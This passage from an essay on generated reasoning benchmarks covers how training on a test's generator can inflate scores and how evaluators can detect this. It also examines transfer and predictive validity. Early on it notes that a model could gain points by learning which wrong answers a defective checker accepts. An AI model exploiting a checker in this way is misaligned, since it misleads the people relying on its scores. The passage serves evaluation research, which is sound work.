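But every clue still has one of three forms, and a model can learn a routine that handles all three: put the runner from "X finished first" at the front, join runners linked by "directly after" into blocks, and order the blocks with the "X beat Y" clues. The routine still works when a new seed changes the names and positions.

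Practice on a generator's problems also teaches a model the answer format and any incidental patterns in those problems. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained models on Reasoning Gym, rewards rose sharply at the start, and they attribute this partly to the model learning the format.

A model can learn the generator's mistakes. *LoGRA* (2026), a study of a training method, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on eight Reasoning Gym tasks and tested it on new instances of the same tasks. The *Reasoning Core* audit confirmed material defects in 13 tasks, including two of these eight, `rectangle_count` and `tsumego`. A third, `codeio`, accepts only one of several right answers. Unless the researchers used a repaired version, their model could have gained points by learning which wrong answers the checker marks as correct.

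### How common this training is

Several developers say they train on public generators. NVIDIA states in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) that it trained the model with Reasoning Gym, in a stage that covered 21 environments and 37 datasets. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), about a later model, describes training on "all available environments" and lists areas such as "inductive and transductive reasoning". Reasoning Gym was probably among those environments, but we can't confirm this from a list of areas.

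ByteDance's Seed team helped build the Enigmata puzzle collection. In *Enigmata*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) report using its puzzles to train Seed1.5-Thinking, a model with 200 billion parameters. Researchers at MiniMax, another Chinese developer, helped build SynLogic. The model card *SynLogic-7B* describes a small model trained on 16,000 SynLogic problems.

The same software is often used to both train and test models. NVIDIA describes its NeMo Gym library as a tool for "evaluating and improving" models, with popular benchmarks and training environments.

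Developers also write training tasks that resemble a test without using its generator:

- *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a financial training environment that targets the abilities measured by a named benchmark, the Vals.ai Finance Agent.
- *TRON* based the ability areas of its visual generators on a survey of existing tests.
- Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SynLogic*, took some of their 35 tasks from the logic benchmarks BBH and BBEH. Nearly all the benchmarks they looked at had kept their generation code private, so they wrote their own. They confirmed that no training problem was identical to a test problem, but this check can't detect practice on the same kind of problem.

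Training also tends to concentrate on the difficulty levels that are most useful for testing. *LoGRA* tried 89 tasks and kept those on which the model scored about 25% to 60%, and NVIDIA removed problems that Nemotron 3 Super already solved consistently. An evaluator who drops levels where every model scores close to 0% or 100% keeps much the same range.

The companies that make the leading closed models generally don't publish a list of their training environments, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT, Claude or Gemini models have been trained on Reasoning Gym, a private copy of it or neither. A closed model's score on a public generator could therefore reflect anything from no training on similar problems to training on millions of them.

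### What practice does to scores on the same tasks

Training on a generator's tasks can greatly raise a model's score on them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, scored 9.0% on SynLogic's easier validation set, while SynLogic-7B, built on the same base model, scored 44.4%. The set excludes eight tasks on which the 7B model still scored zero in training after reinforcement learning. If those tasks had been included and SynLogic-7B had failed them all, its average would have been about 34%.

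ByteDance Seed's *Enigmata* also tested its model on the puzzle families it had practised. According to the project page, the developers kept the test's 4,758 instances separate from the training data. The 32-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high on this test. That is a real achievement on those puzzles, but it is weak evidence that the model reasons better than OpenAI's models, which may not have had the same practice.

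#### The ArgGYM experiment

The most informative experiment is in *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), which tests reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, "Tweety is a bird" is a good reason to think Tweety flies, until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. In six of the 12 tasks, the model analyses a set of arguments, for instance by identifying which claims stand. In the other six, it must propose a change that produces a given result, such as defeating a claim, and a program applies the change and checks what happens.

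Each task has 15 levels. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on fresh problems from 82 of the 144 combinations of task and level in levels 1 to 12. They then tested it on 1,440 instances that they had not used in training.

| Test instances | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.4% | 53.3% | 32.9 |
| Practised combinations | about 30% | about 66% | about 36 |
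| Other combinations in levels 1–12 | 15.5% | 45.2% | 29.6 |
| Levels 13–15 | 6.2% | 38.4% | 32.2 |
| The six construction tasks | 24.4% | 80.0% | 55.6 |
| The six analysis tasks | 16.4% | 26.6% | 10.2 |

The row for practised combinations is calculated from the published averages, given that every combination has eight test instances. The gain was almost as large on unpractised combinations, so the model learned more than how to solve particular levels. But an unpractised combination can be a task that the model practised at another level, so this doesn't show whether the model would improve on a new task.

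On ArgGYM's frozen test, a fixed set of another 1,440 instances, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 20.8% to 52.7%. This put it above Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the same series with nearly seven times as many parameters, which scored 39.3% at its best setting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 45.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 82.4%, also at their best settings.

Training didn't help with one kind of problem, in which the model must add preferences between arguments when an argument is only as strong as its weakest part. The model solved none of these test problems before or after training. It earned a reward in only 1 of 2,480 training attempts at this kind of problem, so training had almost no correct answers to reinforce.

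All of this comes from one training run on one small model, so the size of the gain may not apply to others.

### What practice does to scores on related tasks

Stojanovski and colleagues tested whether training carries over to a task that the model was not trained on. For each of five Reasoning Gym categories, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on several tasks and tested it on another task from the same category.

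| Category | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% | 11.7 |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% | 7.4 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% | 6.3 |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% | 2.0 |
| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.3 |

Each figure comes from three runs on the same 50 problems, so the 3.3% for games is about five right answers out of 150, possibly to only two different problems. The researchers see this result as a sign that training can create entirely new reasoning abilities, which is a lot to conclude from so few right answers. The gain in cognition could also be chance. Even the result for algebra comes from one held-out task, and a different choice of task might have given a very different number.

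The gains across categories were sometimes larger. Training on algorithms raised the average algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%, and training on games raised it to 45.6%, even though the models trained on games hardly learned to play them. The researchers suggest that skill at solving puzzles with constraints helps with algebra. It seems at least as likely that the models learned to work more carefully or to present their answers correctly, since either would help with almost any generated task.

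These results mean that training on some families can improve a model's scores even on families its developer never used. The unused families are still a better test than the ones used in training.

### Whether the gain is real

The model may have learned a general method for the task, in which case the score is accurate. ArgGYM supports this interpretation, because the gain extended to levels beyond the training range and the checker tested what each proposed change did. A company that needs software to solve scheduling puzzles shouldn't care whether the model got good at them through practice.

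The other reading is that the score has become a poor sign of how the model handles unfamiliar problems. ArgGYM supports this too. Its analysis and construction tasks use the same rules about which arguments defeat which, yet practice raised scores on construction by more than five times as many points. If the model had mainly learned to understand arguments better, its analysis should have improved more. (The tasks also differ in how strict they are: most analysis tasks require one exact answer, while construction tasks accept many.)

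These readings are compatible because they are about different claims. A score of 53% can correctly measure how often the model solves ArgGYM problems but still be misleading about its reasoning in general. This is a problem if the evaluator chose the task as a sample of unfamiliar problems, because a model that trained on the same generator is already familiar with them.

A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches new abilities or mainly makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each puzzle before RLVR. Given eight independent attempts at a puzzle, it would solve it at least once 83% of the time (1 − 0.8^8). Training could raise its success rate on a single attempt to 50% or more without making any new puzzle solvable.

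*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence for both views. In some studies, the gap between trained and untrained models shrank or vanished when both had the same number of attempts. In others, long training produced solutions that repeated sampling from the untrained model did not, especially where that model was weak. Better consistency is a real improvement for someone who asks a question once. But because the gap can depend on the number of attempts, Tu and colleagues recommend giving both models the same number of attempts, the same prompts and the same token limits.

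Undisclosed training on a test's generator does the most harm when evaluators compare models. SynLogic-32B scored 52.9% on the harder SynLogic validation set, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, scored 33.0%. On KOR-Bench, a separate logic test, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored higher, with 66.6% to SynLogic-32B's 62.2%. An evaluator who had only the SynLogic scores, and didn't know SynLogic-32B had trained on the same generator, would have picked the wrong model for other kinds of logic problems.

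### What an evaluator can do

#### Ask for disclosure

The easiest step is to ask each developer which generators it used in training and publish the answer next to the score. A useful answer is more specific than "We trained on reasoning environments" and includes the task families, the range of difficulty settings, the approximate number of problems, and whether the developer wrote imitations of the test.

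Statements about what a developer left out of the training data are useful too. NVIDIA writes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* that the data for extending the base model to long texts contained nothing in the style of RULER, a generated test of how well models use long texts. This makes the base model's RULER score of 76.8% at one million tokens easier to interpret, though outsiders can't check the claim.

#### Hold back whole families

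If the evaluator keeps some families secret, developers can't train on their generators. Suppose a new model scores 85% on the public families and 60% on the secret ones, while older models that weren't trained on either average 55% and 50%. The gap is 25 points for the new model and 5 for the older ones, so training on the public families probably added about 20 points to the new model's public score. The effect may be larger, because some of the benefit can carry over to the secret families.

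The estimate needs many families. If a model's accuracy varies between families with a standard deviation of 22 points, the gap between 20 public families and 5 secret ones has a standard error of

22 × √(1/20 + 1/5) = 11 points.

Comparing with older models on the same families removes some of this noise, but usually not all of it.

A secret task family must also be unusual. A private Sudoku generator protects very little, because many training collections include Sudoku. Overlap with training tasks is getting harder to avoid as language models write those tasks in bulk. *ReSyn* (2026) and *Scaling the Scaling Logic* both generate diverse collections of them automatically.

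*SAT-RL* (2026) trains models by reinforcement learning on logic puzzles made from true-or-false formulas and tests them on a separate collection, Enigmata, which it calls "out-of-distribution". But the models first practise on 16 other kinds of logic task, so the label is accurate only for the Enigmata families that none of those 16 resemble. Tu and colleagues also cite IFBench, which tests whether models can follow 58 kinds of instruction outside the usual training set. It found that models overfit to a small set of checkable instructions, as an evaluator would expect if practice had inflated scores on familiar families.

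#### Change the rules of a familiar puzzle

A small change in the rules can make a memorised routine fail. In the race puzzle, the prompt could state that exactly one of the clues is false. A model that uses the clue "Dee finished first" to put Dee in first place, without checking whether the clue is true, may then give the wrong order. The generator would need new clues for this version, because four different orders fit the original four clues under the new rule.

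A drop in score doesn't prove that a model relied on a routine, because the new rules may be harder. ArgGYM has two tasks with the same arguments and goal, but one also lets the model add rules that allow no exceptions. With this option, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 86.7% to 60.0%, while Qwen3.5-9B rose from 20.8% to 44.2%. That version also sets a minimum size for accepted answers, which may explain some of the falls. Neither model had trained on ArgGYM's generator, so changes this large can occur without practice. Evaluators therefore need to compare the model they are testing with several models that haven't trained on the generator, preferably ones with similar starting scores.

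Language models can make such changes in bulk. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu and colleagues used them to alter the structure of 30 of Enigmata's 36 puzzle types, and found the new versions slightly more useful for training than the originals. Testing an Enigmata-trained model on both versions would show how much of its skill depends on the original rules.

#### Test sizes outside the trained range

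Larger instances can show whether a method still works when the model can't rely on familiar sizes. ArgGYM tests this with levels 13 to 15, where the trained model did reasonably well, gaining 32 points. However, the levels are a rough guide to difficulty. Once the researchers accounted for structural features of the problems, level had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks. So the problems in levels 13 to 15 may not have differed much from the hardest ones in training.

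This option depends on knowing the range of settings the model was trained on. *LoGRA* reports using Reasoning Gym's default difficulty, so an evaluator could test its model on the library's hard settings. If the range is undisclosed, the evaluator can only guess what it was. The token limit also has to increase as the answers get longer.

#### Write a new generator

A second generator for the same task can show whether a model has learned the task or only patterns specific to one generator. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt SynLogic's puzzles with their own system and produced 35,829 new ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 9.0% on the original test and 9.6% on the rebuilt one, so the two are about equally hard for a model that wasn't trained on SynLogic's puzzles, although scores this low could hide some differences in difficulty. The pair can therefore be used to test SynLogic-7B, which scored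 44.4% on the original test. If its score were much lower on the rebuilt test, it would have learned something specific to the original generator. A similar score would suggest that it had learned to solve these kinds of puzzles, but wouldn't show that it can solve other kinds.

A language model that writes the new generator should come from a different developer than the models under test. When Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-Chat write new task families, DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 65.7% on them, up from 59.1% on the originals. The score of ByteDance's Doubao rose by only 2.6 points. The researchers attribute the larger rise to the shared background of the two DeepSeek models. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the new families, DeepSeek-Reasoner showed no such rise.

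#### Give every model the same practice

An evaluator can train all the open models on the same generator before testing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with arithmetic word problems. The test then shows which model does best after the same extra training. This works for closed models only if their developers offer training as a service. It also can't undo earlier training, so a model that started with much more practice may still be ahead after a short round of extra training.

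## What a score says about other tasks

Suppose a model solves 80% of the puzzles from the race generator without ever having practised on them. The score measures how well the model solves race puzzles, but readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether it reasons well or could plan a week of deliveries. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They call the ability or trait they want to measure a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores support claims about the construct.

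A test has content validity if its tasks cover the ability it is named after, and predictive validity if its scores predict how well models do on other tasks. Most generated tests cover only part of the ability they are named after, and there is little evidence about what their scores predict.

Other AI tests have similar gaps. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences with a team of 29 experts. Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a person's request into a working database query. The review stops at 2024, and its figures are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well.

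### What generators leave out

A generator for staff timetables lists the workers, the shifts and the rules, and the model has to find a timetable that obeys every rule. A restaurant manager with the same problem might write, "Can you sort out next week? Sam's back, but go easy on him."

| Part of the manager's problem | In a typical generated test | What a generator could add |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what "go easy" means | The prompt states the goal and every rule | A simulated manager who answers the model's questions from a stored list of rules |
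| Noticing that nobody has said when Sam can work | The prompt contains all the facts | Instances with a missing fact, where the right answer is that the timetable can't be determined |
| Knowing that a new cook shouldn't run the kitchen alone | The rules replace background knowledge | Facts from a database, which someone has to select and check |
| Deciding whether to look into why Fridays keep going wrong | The prompt supplies the question | Very little, because the program has to know in advance which findings matter |
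| Explaining the timetable to someone who dislikes it | Nothing | Only a task that a person or a language model grades |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. Stojanovski and colleagues include a task in Reasoning Gym only if a program can grade it without human judgment. This makes the grading consistent, but it also limits the library to the parts of reasoning that a program can grade.

Procedurally generated tests with computed answers exclude many kinds of task. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on riddles, ciphers, wordplay and lateral-thinking problems that hobbyists had written for one another. Many of these need general knowledge as well as deduction. A program compared the replies with reference answers, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and number format. It accepted only 45% to 60% of the answers that finally counted as correct, and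 a language model had to judge the rest.

With longer answers, a simple program can even rank models in the wrong order. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) graded summaries of long legal documents in two ways. ROUGE, a standard program, measures how closely the wording matches a reference summary. When the documents filled 128,000 tokens, it gave the small model Llama-3.1-8B 24.7 points and GPT-4o 23.8. A language model that checked the summaries claim by claim gave Llama 38.8 and GPT-4o 53.5.

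A test may cover less than its name suggests. Deveci and colleagues introduce ArgGYM with the examples of a lawyer who revises a judgment when new evidence arrives and a doctor who has to decide with incomplete information. But almost all of ArgGYM's tasks give the model a formal list of premises, rules and preferences. The model never has to decide whether a witness is reliable or which medical test to order. ArgGYM tests the logic of revising a conclusion, which is only part of what the lawyer and the doctor do.

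### Whether a narrow test isolates one skill

One can argue that the narrowness of generated tests is an advantage. Stojanovski and colleagues, for example, say that precise control over the problems lets researchers isolate specific reasoning abilities. If a test mixed deduction, general knowledge and tact, it would be hard to tell why a model failed.

A narrow task can still need several skills. To work out the finishing order of a race from clues, a model has to read the clues, combine them, keep track of the result and write the answer in the right format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a specific output format, which can be difficult for models. They recommend testing such extra skills separately. For the race puzzle, the evaluator could give the model the finishing order and ask it to copy that order in the required format. If the model gets 98% of these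 right but only 80% of the normal puzzles, formatting explains few of its failures.

"Deduction" may not be a single skill either. In Waugh's tests on human-made logic puzzles, the best model solved 100% of norinori puzzles but only 6.7% of heyawake puzzles, although both involve shading grid cells according to a few rules. The models' ranking also depended on whether they could check their moves, because checking helped GPT-5.2 far more than Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking.

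*lmgame-Bench* (2025) broke down models' scores on games and common benchmarks into a few underlying abilities. Each game drew on a mixture of these abilities, which didn't always have a clear meaning.

Scores from generated tests are most useful for comparisons within one task family. If accuracy falls when only the number of clues rises, the evaluator learns that the model handles those puzzles less well with more clues. But this won't help a restaurant manager if the model's main weakness is misunderstanding requests.

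### What long-text tests predict

Researchers check whether scores on one test predict scores on another by giving both tests to the same models and calculating a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

The most direct evidence on generated tasks comes from tests of searching long texts. In the "needle in a haystack" test, a program hides a statement among unrelated essays, and the model must find it. RULER, a set of generated tasks, includes harder versions with decoy statements. Yen and colleagues compared such tasks with realistic ones, such as answering questions about books and ranking search results, using 35 models and texts of 128,000 tokens. None of the generated tasks had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic ones.

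The scores of a few models (out of 100, at the same length) show what can go wrong:

| Model | Finding the needle | Answering from retrieved passages | Ranking passages | Answering with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2-57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

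GPT-4o and the two Llama models all have perfect needle scores, but GPT-4o is far better at answering with citations. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-57B found the needle about equally often, yet Gemini did much better on everything else. Gemini also scored 91.0 on a set of harder recall tasks at this length, so its low needle score probably comes from a quirk of the needle test.

Poor difficulty settings explain part of the weak correlation. Most models found the needle either almost always or almost never, which left little difference between their scores. Adding decoys spread the scores out and improved the prediction. But the best predictors were questions that the model had to answer from retrieved passages. The irrelevant passages in those questions were real text on a related subject, which suggests that generated tests would predict better with more realistic distractors.

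These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem has continued. *CoPE* (2026), which compares ways of encoding word positions in a text, reports near-perfect scores for every method on two RULER tasks at 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, although the methods differed significantly on realistic tasks. On another synthetic task, every method stayed at about 35% from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, so the score couldn't show how well a method handled longer texts.

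Correlations between tasks within a test don't show whether any of them predicts performance on work outside it. *RULER* (2024) correlated 18 versions of its own tasks across eight models and kept 13 that weren't redundant, which is a sensible way to avoid duplicates.

Yen and colleagues also found that the realistic tasks often correlated poorly with one another. For example, models' scores for giving correct answers were not strongly related to their scores for citing valid sources. If two tasks rank models differently, no single score can predict both well.

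### Predicting software and agent scores

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of four expensive agent tests from cheap questions in 19 other tests. The cheap questions included planning problems, exam questions, short programming tasks and visual puzzles. The agent tests included SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs whose scores OpenAI has stopped reporting, and GAIA, a set of research questions that need web browsing.

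For each agent test, the researchers selected the 100 questions that seemed most useful for predicting the scores of 13 models. They then used these questions to predict the score of a 14th model, and repeated the process with each of the 14 models left out in turn.

| Agent test | Average error in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
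| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

This is a good result for a method that costs less than 1% as much as running the agent tests. But SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error and the weakest correlation, probably because the models' scores were close together. A prediction can be only 2 points off and still put two such models in the wrong order. With 14 models, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The correlation fell to 0.39 when the researchers skipped the step that resamples the agent test's problems to allow for noise in the scores.

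The pool included PlanBench and ACPBench, which contain the kind of planning problems that generators produce. Because the method mixes questions from many tests, its results don't show how well a planning score alone would predict performance on software work.

#### Other correlations

Few studies have compared a generated reasoning test with other reasoning tests, but Deveci and colleagues did so for ArgGYM. Across 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting, ArgGYM scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with scores on δ-NLI, which is about whether new evidence strengthens or weakens a conclusion. The correlation was 0.70 with LogicNMR, which is about rules with exceptions, and −0.38 with DEFREASING, which is about whether members of a group inherit its properties.

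With only 12 results, the interval for the correlation of −0.38 runs from about −0.8 to 0.3, so the true relationship may be weakly positive. A correlation can also be low because scores on one test vary little. All 12 combinations scored between 81.7% and 85.5% on LogicBench, another logic test, while their ArgGYM scores ranged from 1.3% to 39.3%.

Games give mixed results too. *lmgame-Bench* found that scores on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated strongly with mathematics and coding benchmarks. Ace Attorney, a text-heavy courtroom game, correlated with a language benchmark instead. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025), the correlations between one conversational game and 12 cognitive tests ranged from −0.04 to 0.98. An evaluator who calculates many correlations and reports only the highest will overestimate the link.

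No one seems to have run the most useful study, which would test at least 30 models on a broad generated collection such as Reasoning Gym, a set of human-written puzzles, and some software and agent tasks, and then correlate the scores. Until someone does, claims that a Reasoning Gym average predicts everyday reasoning or software work are mostly guesses. Results on generated and public tests can disagree. In DecisionPivot, two models scored almost the same on public tests but were 26 points apart in group accuracy on the generated ones.

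### Why a high correlation may only reflect general strength

Models with more parameters and better training tend to do better at almost everything. Two tests can therefore rank models similarly even if they have no particular skill in common. Suppose tests A and B each have a correlation of 0.9 with general strength, G, and are otherwise unrelated. They will still have a correlation of

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

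with each other, which is also the average that Song and colleagues report.

A partial correlation estimates what remains after removing the effect of general strength:

(r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²)).

If the correlation between A and B is 0.85 in this example, the partial correlation is 0.04/0.19, or 0.21, so most of the apparent link disappears.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did something similar with real scores from 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a varied set of reasoning and language tasks. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each score that was predictable from the model's number of parameters. But models of the same size can differ greatly in how well their developers trained them, so the remaining correlation may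 still be largely due to general strength.

The correlations between individual pairs varied a lot. Two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list had a correlation of 0.93. "Web of lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth, had a correlation of only 0.11 with a task about sports. The web puzzle resembles many generated tests, and its scores said almost nothing about sports knowledge. (Its questions have only two possible answers, so lucky guesses may have weakened the correlation.)

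*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which covers 60 models and 44 benchmarks, similarly finds that a small number of shared factors explains much of the variation in scores and that many benchmarks overlap.

The questions Song and colleagues' method selected also suggest that it relies partly on the models' general strength. Of the 100 questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 test visual understanding, although SWE-bench Verified contains only text. The researchers explain that most of the models can already do the simple coding questions, so the visual ones separate them better. That makes sense, but it means a good prediction doesn't show that the questions test software skills.

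A prediction based on general strength can still help someone choose between a weak model and a strong one. It is much less useful for choosing between two leading models of similar strength, because that choice depends on specific skills that a measure of general strength leaves out. An evaluator should therefore check whether the test predicts anything that an ordinary benchmark average doesn't.

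### Training on generated problems and testing elsewhere

Researchers can also train a model on generated problems and see whether its scores on other tests improve. The results so far are mixed, and some of the gains may have little to do with reasoning.

#### Mathematics after Reasoning Gym

Stojanovski and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about 3 billion parameters, on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. They trained Llama for 800 steps and Qwen for 600, then tested both on GSM8K and the harder MATH.

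| Model | Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 77.1% | 77.6% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 45.1% | 46.2% | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 48.5% | 58.2% | +9.7 |

If we treat the scores before and after training as independent, the published standard errors give intervals of about ±3.2 points for the changes on GSM8K and ±1.9 points for the changes on MATH. Only the 9.7-point gain is clearly too large to be explained by chance.

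That gain may not come from better mathematics. Wu and colleagues investigated a case in which Qwen2.5 models, unlike Llama models, improved on MATH problems even when trained with random rewards. The test format may also have contributed, because the models saw eight worked examples before each GSM8K problem but none before the MATH problems. A model that has learned in training how to lay out an answer would benefit more when it has no examples to copy. Training another copy of Qwen on the same tasks with random rewards would help separate these explanations.

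#### Four collections compared

In *Reasoning Core*, researchers gave SmolLM3-3B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions, ordinary supervised training on a mixture of web text, instructions and conversations. In four other versions, they replaced 20% of the training tokens with generated problems and their answers but kept the number of training updates at 2,400. Each result is an average over five seeds.

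| Generated problems | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH-test | MMLU subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| *Reasoning Core* | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 | 42.1 |

DROP tests reading comprehension, BBH-test consists of the algorithmic tasks in BBH, and the MMLU subset tests knowledge in subjects other than mathematics, logic and computer science. After training on Reasoning Gym problems, the DROP score rose and the BBH-test score fell, both by more than the variation between seeds would normally produce. The BBH-test score fell even though Reasoning Gym has more generators for algorithms than for anything else, so resemblance between two tasks is a poor guide to whether training on one will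 help with the other.

The order of the collections also changed with the model and the length of training, so this table doesn't establish a general ranking. *Reasoning Core* reports the comparison, and its own collection has answers designed for this kind of training. Reasoning Gym and SynLogic are mainly for reinforcement learning, and their answers can have more complex formats.

#### ArgGYM's thirteen outside tests

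Deveci and colleagues measured transfer most broadly, testing Qwen3.5-4B on thirteen other benchmarks before and after RLVR on ArgGYM. The training raised the model's score on new ArgGYM problems by 33 points.

| Outside test | Subject | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | Conflicting rules | 92.8 | 93.9 | +1.1 |
| LogicNMR | Rules with exceptions | 94.1 | 95.5 | +1.4 |
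| δ-NLI | Effect of new evidence | 82.4 | 84.4 | +2.0 |
| DEFREASING | Inherited properties | 70.0 | 70.2 | +0.2 |
| Belief-R | Revising conclusions | 49.9 | 49.6 | −0.3 |
| LogicBench | Logic | 84.4 | 84.2 | −0.2 |
| Multi-LogiEval | Logic in several steps | 75.6 | 74.8 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 95.7 | 96.2 | +0.5 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 98.0 | 98.6 | +0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 79.7 | 80.2 | +0.5 |
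| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 74.4 | 79.8 | +5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 73.2 | 78.5 | +5.3 |
| BBEH | Varied reasoning | 48.3 | 50.9 | +2.6 |

The largest gains are on the three tests with the longest answers, and much of the improvement comes from finishing within the token limit. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the share of replies that hit the limit fell from 13.5% to 6.6%. Among problems where neither version of the model hit the limit, the gains shrink to 1.9 points on GPQA Diamond, 2.1 on LiveCodeBench and 1.1 on BBEH. The remaining gains on GPQA Diamond and BBEH are small enough to be chance. Finishing sooner helps users, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning about arguments.

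The Belief-R result is the most informative because the benchmark tests, in ordinary language, whether a model revises an earlier conclusion when new evidence calls for it, which is very close to the ability ArgGYM is meant to target. The model almost never revised its conclusions before training, and training on ArgGYM didn't change that. On LogicBench's yes-or-no questions about reasoning with exceptions and priorities, its score fell by 2 points after training.

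The training transferred somewhat to tests that, like ArgGYM, spell out their rules and exceptions. On BoardgameQA, scores rose by 4.4 points on the problems with the longest chains of reasoning but fell by 1.2 points on those with the shortest. Part of the gain on δ-NLI came from the model giving readable answers more often. All these figures are for one model after one training run.

### Why training gains don't show that a score predicts

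A training experiment changes one model and measures how its scores on other tasks change, while a correlation compares the scores of different models as they already are. Either can give a positive result when the other does not.

The visual puzzles in Song and colleagues' study helped to predict software scores because strong models tend to be good at both, but training on visual puzzles probably wouldn't turn a model into a good programmer. Conversely, training on Reasoning Gym might make a model better at MATH even if Reasoning Gym scores were too noisy, or too close to 100%, to predict which of two models would score higher on it.

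Training can also break a correlation that held before. Suppose models with high ArgGYM scores usually do well on an outside test, and an evaluator uses this to predict a new model's outside score. If the new model was trained on ArgGYM, the prediction will probably be too high. The correlation came from differences in general strength and related skills, and training on one generator raises the score without changing those much. Qwen3.5-4B gained more than 30 points on ArgGYM from training, while eight of its thirteen outside scores changed by less than 1.2 points.

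An evaluator needs results from many models on both the generated test and another test to claim that scores on the first predict performance on the second. If a developer claims that the generated problems are useful for training, the evidence should come from training runs with a suitable control, such as the same amount of training on other data.

### How to check a score against its intended use

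The steps below use the restaurant timetable as an example:

1. **Name the intended use.** "Measures planning" is too vague to test. "Helps restaurants choose a model for weekly timetables from a manager's messages" says who will use the score, for which decision and with what kind of input.

2. **Choose an outside measure.** It could be 100 past requests from managers, with people grading the timetables that the models produce. The requests shouldn't come from the same templates as the test, or shared wording could create the correlation. The grading also has to be consistent. If repeating the measurements gives a correlation of 0.9 for the generated test and 0.5 for the outside measure, even a perfect link between them would show up as only √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67.

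3. **Test the prediction on new models.** The evaluator should fix the task families, settings and weights first, and then predict the outside scores of models that played no part in those choices. It is best to leave out whole model families. Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, so when they predicted the score of GPT-5.2, the closely related GPT-5.2 Codex was still among the 13 others. Tuning a collection to one measure can also backfire. The makers of *Reasoning Core* selected 50 Reasoning Gym tasks for training by their effect on one set of development tasks, and the selection did worse than the full collection on most other measures.

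4. **Compare it with a simpler prediction.** If an average of common benchmarks predicts the managers' results just as well, the generated test adds nothing for this purpose. This comparison needs many models. A correlation of 0.67 has an interval of about 0.5 to 0.8 with 50 models, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 with 14.

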